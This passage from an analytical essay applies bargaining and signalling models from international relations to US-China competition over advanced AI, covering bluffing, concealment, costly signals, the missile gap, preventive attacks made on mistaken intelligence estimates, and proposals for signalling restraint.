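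A government that thinks it is strong should take it seriously when a rival is willing to fight, because the rival presumably has private information suggesting that it is strong too. If Washington expected Beijing to give way over chip controls and Beijing instead prepared for a confrontation, American officials should raise their estimate of China's hidden capabilities.

Fey and Ramsay's proof assumes that war happens only if both sides choose it, and that either side can choose a settlement instead, even at the last moment. They make these assumptions to isolate mutual optimism from other causes of war, and don't claim that every crisis satisfies them.

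Slantchev and Tarar reply that the result depends entirely on the assumptions, which let one side impose peace on an opponent who would rather fight. To show this, they change the demand game so that A can always reopen negotiations after B has decided to attack. B then can't fight without A's consent, so war never happens, but A never concedes anything and B is stuck permanently with terms it finds worse than war. In the ordinary game, they argue, either side can keep the peace, A by making the smaller demand or B by accepting the larger one. War breaks out only when A is confident enough to risk the larger demand and B is strong enough to refuse it, which Slantchev and Tarar count as mutual optimism.

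Fey and Ramsay also object that A has lost its optimism by the time the war starts. When B rejects the demand of 0.8, A learns that B is strong and would like to take the demand back. Slantchev and Tarar answer that this is true only when B has two possible types. Suppose B could be weak, moderate or strong, and A thinks the three equally likely. A would win a war with probability 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25 respectively, and fighting costs each side 0.1. A does best to demand 0.85, which only a weak B accepts. After a refusal, A knows that B isn't weak. If A could make one more demand, it would still ask for 0.6, which is worth 0.375 on average, rather than 0.35, which B would certainly accept. A strong B would refuse again, so what A learned from the first refusal wouldn't be enough to prevent war.

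Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, maintain that when either side can start a war alone, mutual optimism is neither always necessary nor always sufficient for one. Part of their disagreement with Slantchev and Tarar is about what counts as optimism. In the original two-type example, with even odds that B is strong or weak, A thinks it has a 55 per cent chance of winning, while a strong B knows its own chance is 60 per cent. These estimates conflict, since they add up to more than 100 per cent. But A values a fight at only 0.45 and B values it at 0.5, so a division that gave A 0.48 and B the rest would leave both better off than fighting. They fight because A demands 0.8 in the hope that B is weak. A is optimistic in Slantchev and Tarar's sense, but it doesn't want a war.

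For the AI race, Slantchev and Tarar's assumptions are more realistic, because a government can sabotage a data centre or impose an embargo without its rival's consent. The dice game still holds a useful lesson for negotiators, who should treat an unexpected refusal as evidence. But they may get that evidence only after making a threat they can't easily withdraw.

### Choosing to keep rivals guessing

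In the demand-and-risk example, B's strength is given. *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War* (Meirowitz and Sartori, 2008) explains why governments might create uncertainty about their own strength. In its models, two states begin with no secrets, invest in military capacity and then bargain. Each has an incentive to keep the other guessing about exactly how much capacity it has, even though this creates a risk of war.

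A simpler case than theirs shows how this can happen. The numbers are the same as before, but B starts out weak and decides in secret whether to become strong, which lowers its payoff by 0.1. If A were certain that B had armed, it would demand only 0.5, and B would gain 0.1 by not arming. If A were certain that B hadn't armed, it would demand 0.8, and B would do better to arm and fight, which is worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, than to accept the remaining 0.2. So A can't be certain either way. In the only stable outcome, B arms with probability 0.6 and A demands 0.8 a third of the time. They fight when B has armed and A demands 0.8, which happens in 0.6 × 1/3 = 20 per cent of cases.

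If B could prove that it had armed, it would show A the evidence, A would demand 0.5, and they wouldn't fight. Lindsey notes that Meirowitz and Sartori also find that states stay at peace when they can reveal their capabilities perfectly. This condition is hard to meet for AI, because a demonstration can prove that a developer has a certain capability, but not that it has nothing better.

This is probably not the main reason for secrecy in AI. Companies hide their methods mostly so that competitors can't copy them, and would do so even if governments never bargained over AI. But secrecy has the same effect on bargaining whatever the motive. A government that inherits its companies' secrets will negotiate with a rival that can't see what it has, and may find this useful. In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro add that a rival that fears an undetected build-up may attack without conclusive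 evidence of one.

Diplomacy can strengthen the incentive to arm. *Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization* (Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues, 2013) models two countries that can each arm in secret before they bargain. Direct talks help them settle once a crisis has begun, especially when both are strong. But because talks make it safer to be strong, countries are more likely to arm, and in some cases the overall chance of war rises. A mediator who has no private information and no power to punish can avoid this side effect and still help the countries settle.

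The channel for AI talks that Washington and Beijing agreed to set up in May 2026 could in theory encourage secret programmes in the same way. The risk is probably small, because both countries have much stronger reasons to build advanced AI than the hope of better terms in a crisis. Still, if talks calm one dispute, that does not show that they reduce the danger overall.

### Can the prize be divided?

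All these models assume that the two sides can split what they are fighting over. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) instead model the race for a powerful new technology as a contest with one winner. They think it makes "little sense" to describe such a race as bargaining over shares of a pie, because the reward may be enormous and power may shift suddenly to whoever gets there first. They cite Vladimir Putin's remark that the leader in AI will be "the ruler of the world".

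Suppose the side with the larger share of AI capability takes everything, a prize worth 1. A would win a conflict with probability 0.7, and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, so a conflict is worth 0.6 to A and 0.2 to B. No division of capability satisfies both sides, because an unequal split gives one of them nothing, and an equal split gives each an even chance, worth 0.5, which is less than A expects from fighting.

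They could still agree to a lottery. A draw that A wins with probability 0.7 is worth 0.7 to A and 0.3 to B, so both prefer it to fighting. Fearon mentions that Mafia families have apparently avoided wars by drawing lots for construction contracts. A race under agreed rules would work much like such a lottery. If both countries met minimum safety standards and didn't sabotage each other, the one with more computer chips would have better odds of winning, and both would avoid the damage of a conflict.

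However, nobody could force the loser to accept the result, or force a winner with a decisive strategic advantage to share. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that a country could accept a rival's superintelligence if the rival could guarantee to share the wealth and leave other countries alone, because that would be far more attractive than risking a nuclear war. So in principle the two sides can divide the benefits of AI, but they lack a way to make the division binding. The objection of Emery-Xu and colleagues is a good one, but it points mainly to a commitment problem. It is also much weaker if Fearon is right that AI won't overturn nuclear deterrence, because then the race is largely about markets and influence, which countries have always found some way to divide.

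In practice, governments would negotiate over narrower terms than "who wins". They can limit the pace of development by almost any amount, since a cap on a training run can be set at any number of operations and a pause can last any number of days. A small change in a cap might still have a large effect. If an intelligence explosion begins at some level of compute, a cap just above that level is worth far more to the leader than one just below it. But nobody knows where that level is, or whether it exists, so lowering the cap slightly changes the odds of an explosion only slightly.

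Some kinds of access are easier to limit or withdraw than others. The United States can sell China more or fewer chips, or less powerful ones, and can deliver them in instalments that stop if China breaks the deal. A company can also cut off a customer who sends questions to its model. But once a country has received a copy of a model's weights, that access can't be withdrawn.

Inspection is only partly divisible. Two governments can agree on the number of sites, visits and hours, but an inspector could learn all of a valuable training method on the first visit. Inspection also affects the other terms, because if A has cautiously demanded only 0.5, it may raise its demand to 0.8 once inspectors find that B is weak. A weak B will therefore resist inspection until the other terms are fixed, while a strong B should welcome it unless the inspectors would learn something that helps A compete or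 fight.

Negotiating these terms together may help. Trager finds in *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy* that when two states bargain over two issues instead of one, statements alone can change what the other side believes and does. This is presumably because a state that calls one issue vital weakens its claim to care as much about the other. If China told the United States that it needed chips much more than it minded inspections, the statement might be credible because it would weaken China's case against inspections. In Trager's model, however, war can become more likely when the state receiving a threat is less likely to be willing to fight.

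Agreements on pace, access and inspection would not settle what the eventual leader does with its lead. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States could convince rivals that it wouldn't use advanced AI to threaten their survival. The paper finds that this is difficult if everyone is certain that America will gain overwhelming power, and easier if rivals doubt that such power is possible, that America is close to it, or that America would want to use it against them.

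The bargaining model shows why these doubts help. Suppose that fighting now is worth 0.2 to B, and that A promises to leave B a share of 0.4 later. If A is certain to gain the power to take everything, B should accept only if it thinks A is more likely than not to keep its word. Now suppose B thinks there is only an even chance that A will gain that power, and that A will otherwise have to honour the deal. The promise is then worth 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 to B even if B doesn't trust A at all, and any trust makes settling better than fighting.

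## Bluffing and concealment

A racer may gain by looking stronger or weaker than it is, depending on how its rivals would respond. A company that seems unbeatable can attract investors and persuade competitors to put their money elsewhere, and a government that seems able to hit back may deter an attack. But looking strong can provoke export controls, sabotage or a rival's crash programme, so a racer that fears these responses will want to look harmless.

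For example, suppose B can spend 20 on a crash programme to beat A to a prize worth 100. The programme helps B most if the race is close. With invented numbers:

| How A looks to B | B's chance without the programme | B's chance with it | Value added for B | Does B run it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far behind | 85% | 95% | 10 | No |
| Level | 40% | 70% | 30 | Yes |
| Far ahead | 5% | 10% | 5 | No |

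If A is really level with B, it gains by seeming far ahead or far behind. If A is far behind, a boast that makes it look level will trigger the programme.

Governments may be harder to discourage than companies, which can leave a market. If B thinks losing would threaten its survival and so values winning at 1,000, even the extra 5 percentage points in the last row are worth 50. B will run the programme however strong or weak A looks.

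### Feigning weakness

In autumn 1950, American-led United Nations forces were advancing through North Korea, and China wanted to stop them from unifying Korea. A show of force might have deterred them, but *Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev 2010) describes how China instead moved more than 300,000 soldiers into North Korea in secret. The soldiers hid by day, and officers could shoot anyone who moved while an aircraft was overhead. American commanders thought that at most about 70,000 Chinese troops faced their 440,000. They launched an offensive on 24 November, and a Chinese counterattack defeated it.

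China's secrecy made its threats less believable, but it protected its army. If the Americans had seen the troops and decided to advance anyway, they could have bombed them before the battle.

In Slantchev's model, A makes a demand that B can accept or fight over, and B can pay to prepare before it fights. A strong A has a reason to look weak if preparing is worth the cost against a strong opponent but not against a weak one. Take a prize worth 1 and preparations that cost B 0.1. They cut a strong A's chance of winning from 0.8 to 0.6 and a weak A's from 0.2 to 0.15. If *q* is the probability, in B's judgement, that A is strong, B should prepare when

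0.2*q* + 0.05(1 − *q*) > 0.1,

which means when *q* is above one third.

Suppose B initially thinks A is equally likely to be weak or strong. In the outcome that Slantchev studies, a weak A always makes a modest demand, while a strong A makes a large demand half the time and the modest one otherwise. A third of modest demands then come from a strong A, a proportion just low enough to keep B from preparing. If each side loses 0.02 by fighting, the modest demand is for 0.42 of the prize. A strong A would get 0.58 from fighting a prepared B and 0.78 from fighting an unprepared one, so it partly hopes that B will refuse.

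A strong A hides less often when surprise is worth more. If it would beat an unprepared B with probability 0.9 instead of 0.8, B should prepare whenever *q* is above one fifth, and A can copy the modest demand only a quarter of the time. A government that expects a surprise from secret AI to be catastrophic will likewise take precautions even when it thinks such a surprise is unlikely, so its rival has less to gain from secrecy.

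Slantchev concludes that a rival's failure to show strength is poor evidence that it is weak. In Fey and Ramsay's dice game, a rival's willingness to fight is a sign of its strength. Concealment makes that sign less reliable, because a government that has deliberately made its rival overconfident can't learn much from the rival's confidence.

### What a demonstration gives away

Some capabilities stop working once an adversary knows about them. Green and Long's *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020) finds that states are more likely to reveal a secret capability when they could replace it and the adversary would struggle to counter it. A state should therefore hide a capability that is unique and easy to counter.

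Green and Long's earlier article, *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (2017), gives examples of both concealing and revealing capabilities. According to East German intelligence, the United States developed a programme called CANOPY WING in the early 1980s to disrupt Soviet military command systems. Green and Long explain that Washington kept quiet because the Soviets could probably have repaired the weaknesses fairly easily. In 1983, however, it published intercepted Soviet radio traffic to show that Moscow was lying about how it had shot down a Korean airliner. It could risk this because it had other ways to listen and the Soviet air defence forces were likely to resist an expensive overhaul of their communications.

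Whether it is better to conceal or reveal a capability can change with time. In the 1960s the United States could track Soviet missile submarines and kept this secret until a spy ring in the US Navy gave it away. The Soviets then built longer-range missiles and kept their submarines nearer home. By the 1980s the Americans had regained some of the capability, and admirals discussed it openly in Congress. Austin Long explains in *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (International Security, 2021) that the Americans had become confident the Soviets couldn't easily build quieter submarines. They wanted Moscow to see an industrial "mountain" too high to climb. This case corresponds to the last row of the table above.

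Long thinks such disclosures work best in peacetime. In a crisis, the adversary can back down, fix the weakness and return to the dispute two years later.

A state can also reveal what a weapon does while hiding how it works. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, suggests demonstrating that a missile can hit ships at a given distance but keeping the technical data secret. OpenAI did something similar when it published hundreds of mathematical results from an unreleased model. The results showed that the model was good at mathematics but gave competitors little help in building a similar model.

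Under Green and Long's test, a government should hide its AI's best hacking technique but can safely reveal its data centres, because a rival short of chips can't quickly match them. Training methods fit the test less well because a rival would copy a better method instead of countering it, which gives the owner an even stronger reason for secrecy.

### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested its first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, that October. Its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, later boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages".

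American estimates of Soviet missile numbers rose quickly. *Are you really in a race?* takes its figures from Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear strategy at the RAND Corporation. He recalled that in 1958 the Air Force and the CIA expected several hundred Soviet ICBMs by 1960 or 1961 and thousands later in the decade. The 1959 National Intelligence Estimate was lower, at 140 to 200 missiles on launchers by mid-1961.

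The U-2 spy plane and then the Corona satellites gave analysts a much better view. In September 1961 a new national estimate, published in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers. Ellsberg remembered a count of four missiles at a single site, compared with about 40 American ones. *Are you really in a race?* dates that count to the June 1961 estimate, but this is probably a mistake, because the September estimate was a "sharp downward revision" of June's.

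The new figure still involved some guesswork, because the analysts had good coverage of only a little more than half of the most likely areas. Air Force intelligence dissented, claiming that there were already about 50 launchers and that there would be 250 by mid-1963. The other agencies expected 75 to 125 by that date.

The analysts now believed that Soviet leaders had decided around 1958 to build only a few of their cumbersome first ICBMs and wait for a better design. Most Soviet missile strength was in 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, mainly aimed at Europe.

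Khrushchev's bluff worked partly because some of it was true. The tests proved that his engineers could build an ICBM, but they didn't show how many his factories were making, and Soviet secrecy kept outsiders from checking. In *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA history, Bird and Bird also blame biased analysis. Analysts did pay attention to what Soviet leaders said. The CIA's June 1961 estimate has a section on "pertinent Soviet statements" in its discussion of how many missiles Moscow meant to build (CIA, 1961).

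The United States responded to the Soviet successes of 1957 by starting or speeding up about a dozen programmes for strategic attack, according to Bird and Bird. *Are you really in a race?* guesses that the fear of a gap brought the build-up of ICBMs forward by around five years. Soviet boasts were not the only cause, since the tests and Sputnik would have caused alarm anyway. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) holds that the agency's estimates contributed to the crisis, but that the surge in Soviet rocketry caused it. The CIA had a reputation to defend, but the order of events supports this claim.

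Khrushchev hoped his boasts would make the Soviet Union look far ahead of the United States, but Washington feared for its survival and didn't give up. The boasts also hid Soviet restraint, making him look more aggressive than he was. Ellsberg concluded that the Soviets had passed up their only chance to build a force that could disarm the United States, which undermined the belief that they were bent on conquest.

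In a speech in October 1961, the US deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, made clear that the Americans knew there was no missile gap. Khrushchev had withdrawn an ultimatum over Berlin four days earlier and, according to *Are you really in a race?*, took the speech as a deliberate humiliation.

### Talk, costly signals and proof

Khrushchev's boast that the Soviet Union was producing missiles "like sausages" was what game theorists call cheap talk, a statement that requires no sacrifice and commits nobody to anything. In Fearon's model, rivals learn little from such claims because weak states would make them too.

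*Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) shows that cheap talk can change what states believe about each other's intentions when a threatened state can arm, find allies or strike first, rather than only give in or stand firm. Threats are risky when they may provoke such responses, so a state that makes one probably cares about the issue.

A costly signal works because a bluffer would have to pay more than the bluff is worth. Suppose a laboratory gains 30 if its rivals believe its model is strong. A press release costs 1, so any laboratory will issue one. A live demonstration on problems chosen by a rival might cost 10 for a laboratory with a strong model and 50 for one that has to fake the results. Only the strong laboratory will hold the demonstration, so it is convincing. An expensive data centre is a weaker signal, because a laboratory that is behind and hopes to catch up may spend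 as much as the leader.

If laboratories could prove their capabilities for free, secrecy should collapse by itself, a process economists call unravelling. For example, suppose ten laboratories have capabilities scored from 1 to 10, and each wants to look as strong as possible. If all of them stay silent, rivals will assume each has the average score, 5.5, so those with 6 or more will prove their scores. The average of the rest then falls to 3, so laboratories 4 and 5 disclose too. This continues until only the weakest is silent, and its rivals can infer its score.

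This argument fails if proving a capability gives away the method behind it. Suppose laboratories 8, 9 and 10 each have a secret technique, and a convincing demonstration would leak it and lose the laboratory 5 points. Laboratory 10 would be left with 5, so it stays silent, as do 8 and 9. Laboratories 6 and 7 still disclose. The silent group is now laboratories 1 to 5 and 8 to 10, with an average of 5.25, and none of them gains by disclosing. A rival can't tell whether a silent laboratory is one of the weakest or one of the strongest.

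The argument also assumes that everyone wants to look strong. If demonstrating a powerful system would make a laboratory a target for attack, strong laboratories will want to hide what they can do, and weak ones will want to prove that they are harmless. But showing a weak system can't prove that a laboratory has nothing better. Voluntary disclosure can therefore expose bluffers much more easily than it can reassure a frightened government, unless inspectors can also look for what a laboratory hasn't shown.

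### Several audiences for one announcement

Holmes points out that displays of military strength reach voters and allies as well as enemies. AI companies' public statements also reach unintended audiences. A claim that superintelligence is near may be meant for investors, and a warning that China is about to win may be meant for Congress, but officials in Beijing can read both. Together, the two statements suggest that America expects a decisive weapon soon and intends to get it first.

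It would be risky for a Chinese analyst to dismiss all this as salesmanship, because the executives who make such claims have also seen their companies' internal models. Foreign readers may also fail to distinguish a company from its government. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind that mastered the board game Go, as a sign of American state power.

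Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* collects cases in which companies used claims about China in lobbying. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars of public money to keep up. One official later decided this was just a sales pitch. Scale AI, which had won large Pentagon contracts, told President Trump in a full-page newspaper advertisement in January 2025 that America must win "the AI War". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice on Trump's AI Action Plan and brought it into every proposal, including one for looser copyright rules for training data.

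Others used China as an argument against regulation. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests, would let China take the lead.

The companies and their allies reply that the competition is real and that regulation has drawbacks. The head of the American Edge Project, a group funded by Meta, argues that uncoordinated state laws would slow American innovation and give China an opening. Scale AI's Alexandr Wang told Congress that the country that brings AI into warfare fastest will win. Transformer accepts that some of these people are sincere. It discloses in the article that its own main funder, Coefficient Giving, supports work on the dangers of AI and has close links with Anthropic.

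DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 have since shown that the companies were right to take Chinese competition seriously, but the companies had much less evidence about China's aims. China's main AI plan, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI, and the government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's compute, as a state-led project would require. Another reason for caution about the companies' claims is that they use the race to argue for different policies. Anthropic cites the race in support of tighter chip controls, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, says that America wins by sharing its technology.

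American rhetoric has some effect in China. The opening line of Trump's AI Action Plan describes AI as a race for global dominance. At a meeting in Shanghai in summer 2025, a Chinese participant said that this line made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. One person's remark is thin evidence, but it suggests how claims about China's ambitions could become true partly because people make them.

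### Promising restraint

A government that expects to lead may want to signal restraint rather than strength. Patell and Guest look for signals that would rule out American "trampling", their word for using a decisive strategic advantage to threaten a rival's survival.

Ordinary signals face two problems. The power-shift problem is that America's behavior today may be a poor guide to what it would do with overwhelming power. For example, a trillion-dollar fine would matter less to a country that AI had made many times richer. The type-shift problem is that the government's aims can change. A new president may have different aims, and the current president's aims may change once domination becomes possible.

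The type-shift problem can undo even a promise that was sincere when made. In Patell and Guest's model, a rival holds back from preventive war only if *p*, the chance that a restrained America turns aggressive, is no more than *c*/*V*, where *c* is the rival's loss from war and *V* is its loss if America tramples it. If those losses are 10 and 100, the rival will attack when *p* is above 10 per cent. The limit is higher if the rival doubts that America will ever be powerful enough to trample it. If it puts the chance of that at one in four, it will hold back as long as *p* is no more than 40 per cent.

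Spending money doesn't help a government show that it is peaceful, because an aggressive government would make any payment that a restrained one would. Suppose war would cost America 10 as well, and an aggressive America would gain 50 by dominating its rival. A restrained America would pay up to 10 to avoid the war. An aggressive one would pay up to 60, because it also wants to reach the point where it can dominate. Patell and Guest find the same flaw in instalment costs, which a government pays over time whatever it does.

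They see more promise in costs that depend on later behaviour:

- **Tying hands** means making a promise that would be costly to break, for example by giving it in public. Voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, though, and a dominant country may care little about its reputation abroad.
- **Reducible costs** are costs that a government pays now and recovers if it keeps its word. The United States could place AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely, knowing that the host would seize or destroy them if it attacked.
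- **Foreclosure guarantees** would make trampling difficult or impossible, for example through weapons that can fire only in response to an attack.

In the numerical example, a deposit worth more than 50 would remove the gain from trampling. The rival still couldn't tell whether America was aggressive, since both kinds of government would pay the deposit to avoid war, but it would no longer need to know. However, a deposit large enough to matter after an intelligence explosion may be politically impossible today, and a dominant America might take it back by force.

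Foreclosure guarantees are even harder, because developers can't yet make models refuse requests reliably, and rivals would have to be sure that America had no secret models or unrestricted weapons. A model that refused to design weapons might also help build a successor that would design them.

Patell and Guest propose a package of weaker measures for the near term, including regular diplomacy, instructions to AI systems to respect other countries' sovereignty, and closer congressional oversight of covert action and secret weapons programmes. They admit that each measure would probably be inadequate alone, but the package may have to reassure a rival only until it catches up or finds another source of security.

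Rivals can also interpret a promise of restraint as a claim of capability. Patell and Guest warn that new rules for AI-derived weapons could suggest to rivals that such weapons are close, though they think the benefits of the rules probably outweigh this risk. That seems right if a rival already fears an American breakthrough, but less so if it was not already worried.

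## Attacks made on mistaken estimates

A government that doesn't trust its rival's promises of restraint may consider attacking the rival's AI programme before it becomes too powerful. The attack could be anything from a computer virus to a missile strike, and the government would base its decision on guesses about the rival that may be badly wrong.

### When an attack seems worthwhile

Let *p* be the chance that the rival is close to a decisive capability and *L* the loss the government expects if the rival gets it. Let *e* be the chance that an attack would prevent this, and *C* the cost of attacking, including any retaliation. Doing nothing loses *pL* on average. Attacking costs *C* and still leaves an average loss of *p*(1 − *e*)*L*, because some attacks fail. The attack therefore seems worthwhile when

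*p* × *e* × *L* > *C*.

If, for example, *L* is 100, *e* is 0.5 and *C* is 10, the government should attack when *p* is above 10 / (0.5 × 100), or 20 per cent.

Now suppose that one rival programme in twenty really is close. The government's intelligence service issues warnings for 80 per cent of the dangerous programmes, but also for 10 per cent of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 programmes, 50 are dangerous, and 40 of those produce a warning. So do 95 of the 950 harmless ones. Only 40 of the 135 warnings, or about 30 per cent, are correct.

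Since 30 per cent is above the threshold, the government attacks after every warning and is wrong seven times in ten. Half of its attacks on real threats fail, so only 20 of the 135 attacks prevent anything. The government still gains by its own accounting, because those 20 attacks prevent losses of 2,000 and it loses 1,350 by carrying out all 135. This accounting excludes the victims' losses. If each victim loses 30 per attack, the 95 attacks on harmless targets cause losses of 2,850.

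Reducing false alarms helps more than catching every threat, because most programmes are harmless. If the service warned about only 5 per cent of harmless programmes, 46 per cent of its warnings would be correct. If it instead caught every dangerous programme but kept its old rate of false alarms, only 34 per cent would be correct. A second warning about the same programme would raise the chance of a real threat from 30 to 77 per cent if the two warnings were independent, but warnings from two agencies that study the same satellite photographs aren't.

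| Case | *L* | *e* | *C* | Attack if *p* is above | After one warning (30%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 100 | 0.5 | 10 | 20% | Attack |
| Sabotage rarely works | 100 | 0.2 | 10 | 50% | Hold back |
| Attack risks a wider war | 100 | 0.5 | 40 | 80% | Hold back |
| Rival's success would mean conquest | 1,000 | 0.5 | 10 | 2% | Attack |

In the last case, a government with no intelligence would attack, because the base rate of 5 per cent is above the threshold. A government whose intelligence service had looked and found nothing would put the chance at about 1 per cent and not attack.

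Governments can also wait for a second report and attack only if it too is a warning. In the basic case, this is worth 8.8 on average, compared with 4.8 for attacking after the first warning, because most false alarms drop out. Attacking at once becomes the better choice if a rival that is close has more than about a one-in-three chance of finishing before the second report arrives. A government that believes in sudden breakthroughs can therefore attack by mistake even when its intelligence is no worse.

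The chance of success is also hard to judge. After Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq greatly expanded its work on nuclear weapons and hid it better.

### Arming in secret

A rival decides whether to pursue a dangerous capability knowing that others might attack, a choice the example has so far left out. In *Known Unknowns* (2014), Debs and Monteiro find that if a state could see perfectly whether its rival was arming, the threat of attack would deter the rival and there would be peace. If the rival can arm unseen, it may try to finish arming before it can be stopped. The state knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence.

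They also find that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely it is to hit a state that isn't arming. In a simplified version of their argument, A can't see whether B is arming, an attack by A always stops B, and A would lose 100 from an undetected build-up. If B never armed, A would never attack, and B would be tempted to arm. If B always armed, A would always attack. So B arms just often enough that A is indifferent between attacking and holding back.

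If A loses 40 by attacking, this happens when B arms 40 per cent of the time, and 60 per cent of A's attacks hit a B that hasn't armed. If A loses only 10, B arms just 10 per cent of the time, and 90 per cent of the attacks are mistakes. Giving A a weapon that reduces this loss deters B better, but A still attacks occasionally to keep B deterred, and a larger share of its attacks are mistakes.

This result is a reason to doubt that cyberattacks would be an easy, low-risk way to restrain a rival's AI. It probably applies imperfectly, though, because companies would build data centres and train models for commercial reasons even if governments threatened to attack. The threat would therefore deter less than it does in the model, while harmless programmes would still look suspicious.

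*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models one state working on a nuclear weapon while another follows its progress through imperfect intelligence. The observer keeps revising its estimate and may attack once it thinks the other state is close enough to success. It can attack too early because it overestimates the progress, or too late because it underestimates it.

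The passing of time can push an estimate over the threshold for attack without any new evidence. Suppose an observer thinks a secret programme has a 10 per cent chance each year of getting close to a decisive capability, and learns nothing further. The observer's estimate that the programme has got close is 10 per cent after one year, 19 per cent after two and 27 per cent after three. If its threshold is 20 per cent, it attacks in the third year. For AI, where governments measure leads in months, an estimate could cross the threshold much faster.

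### Iraq in 2003

Debs and Monteiro illustrate their theory with the American-led invasion of Iraq, which the George W. Bush administration justified largely by Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction.

The suspicion had a reasonable basis. Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s, and after the 1991 Gulf War inspectors found a much larger nuclear programme than Western intelligence had known about. The inspectors left in 1998. In an October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and, if left alone, would probably have a nuclear weapon by the end of the decade.

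Some of the evidence was already in dispute. The estimate relied partly on aluminium tubes that the CIA thought were for enriching uranium, while experts at the Department of Energy thought they were probably for something else. The State Department's intelligence bureau saw no compelling case that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme. Much of the case for mobile biological laboratories came from a single informant, code-named Curveball, whom American intelligence officers had not questioned directly and who later admitted making up his story. Because several agencies repeated his claims, the claims looked better supported than they were.

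Inspectors returned in November 2002, searched hundreds of sites and found no stockpiles. On 7 March 2003 the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency reported no sign of a revived nuclear programme, and the invasion began less than two weeks later. The government attacked while second reports, like those in the example, were arriving and most of them were negative. Even on the estimate's timetable, a nuclear weapon was years away, so waiting a few more months would have carried little risk.

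The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, concluded in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991. It also found that Saddam Hussein hoped to rebuild some of these weapons once sanctions ended.

Saddam had reasons not to clear up the doubt about his weapons. He told his FBI interrogator in 2004 that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weakness than about the American reaction. Drawing on captured documents and interviews with Iraqi officials, Woods, Lacey and Murray (2006) report in *Saddam's Delusions* that he told colleagues Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction, but rejected a proposal to remove all doubt because that might encourage Israel to attack. He also didn't expect the United States to march all the way to Baghdad. The ambiguity may have deterred Iran, but it also helped persuade Washington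 that Iraq had the weapons.

This explanation may give Saddam too much credit for planning. Braut-Hegghammer (2020) argues in *Cheater's Dilemma* that Iraq did try to show that it had disarmed, but each admission about past weapons proved that it had lied before and gave inspectors new reasons for suspicion. Subordinates who hid or destroyed documents to protect themselves added to that suspicion. If this is right, even a government that wants to prove its innocence may not control its own officials well enough to do so. AI laboratories that have misled a foreign government once might have the same problem.

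Miscalculation only partly explains the invasion of Iraq. Some American officials had wanted to remove Saddam for years, and the administration presented the evidence as much firmer than it was. A better estimate might not have prevented the war, although it would have made it harder to justify to Congress and the public. Vice President Dick Cheney reportedly held that if there was a 1 per cent chance that terrorists were getting a nuclear weapon, America had to respond as if it were certain. With a threshold that low, hardly any intelligence could have prevented an attack.

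### Attacking for fear of being attacked

In Iraq only one side could seriously threaten the other's homeland, but China and the United States would each have to worry that the other might strike first. In AI Frontiers, Jason Ross Arnold describes the resulting "preemptive spiral", in which each government wants to attack first because it fears that the other will attack if it thinks superintelligence is near. Each also knows that the other is reasoning this way.

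Suppose A would lose 40 if B attacked first. A could prevent this by first disabling the units B would use, but would lose 10 by doing so. A should do so if it thinks the chance that B will attack is above 25 per cent. B faces the same choice about A. While the two are evenly matched, each thinks there is a 15 per cent chance that the other will attack, so neither does.

Then A pulls ahead, which gives B a reason to stop A's programme. A knows this, raises its estimate of the chance that B will attack to 30 per cent, and decides to strike first. B can foresee that decision, so it has a reason to act before A does, in addition to its fear of A's programme. Neither would have attacked if it had been sure that the other would hold back. This can happen even if A has no decisive capability, as long as A thinks B believes it has one.

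A government may make such a crisis worse by trying to calm it. Swaine (2026), in *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, describes a closed-door simulation in which the American team believed it was signalling restraint, but the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. The same could happen if an American company moved its chips into a hardened bunker, which the Chinese government might see as either a defence against sabotage or the last step before a bid for superintelligence. Sarah Kreps, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, calls this a "security dilemma", a term from international relations for when one state's efforts to protect itself make others feel less safe.

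There are good reasons to doubt that the spiral would run its full course. Reiter's *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995) finds only three preemptive wars since 1816. Striking first also helps less against AI than it might against missiles. If A destroys B's data centres, B still has its hackers, aircraft and nuclear weapons. To make itself safe, A would have to disable those too, which would mean a much bigger war. The spiral is more plausible for cyber operations, because a government that finds and closes an intruder's way in disarms the intruder, at least for a time. An intruder that fears losing its access therefore has a reason to use it early.

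### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think governments will sabotage dangerous rival projects whether or not anyone plans for it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* they propose turning this tendency into a system of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which a state should expect its rivals to disable any aggressive bid for AI dominance and therefore not make one.

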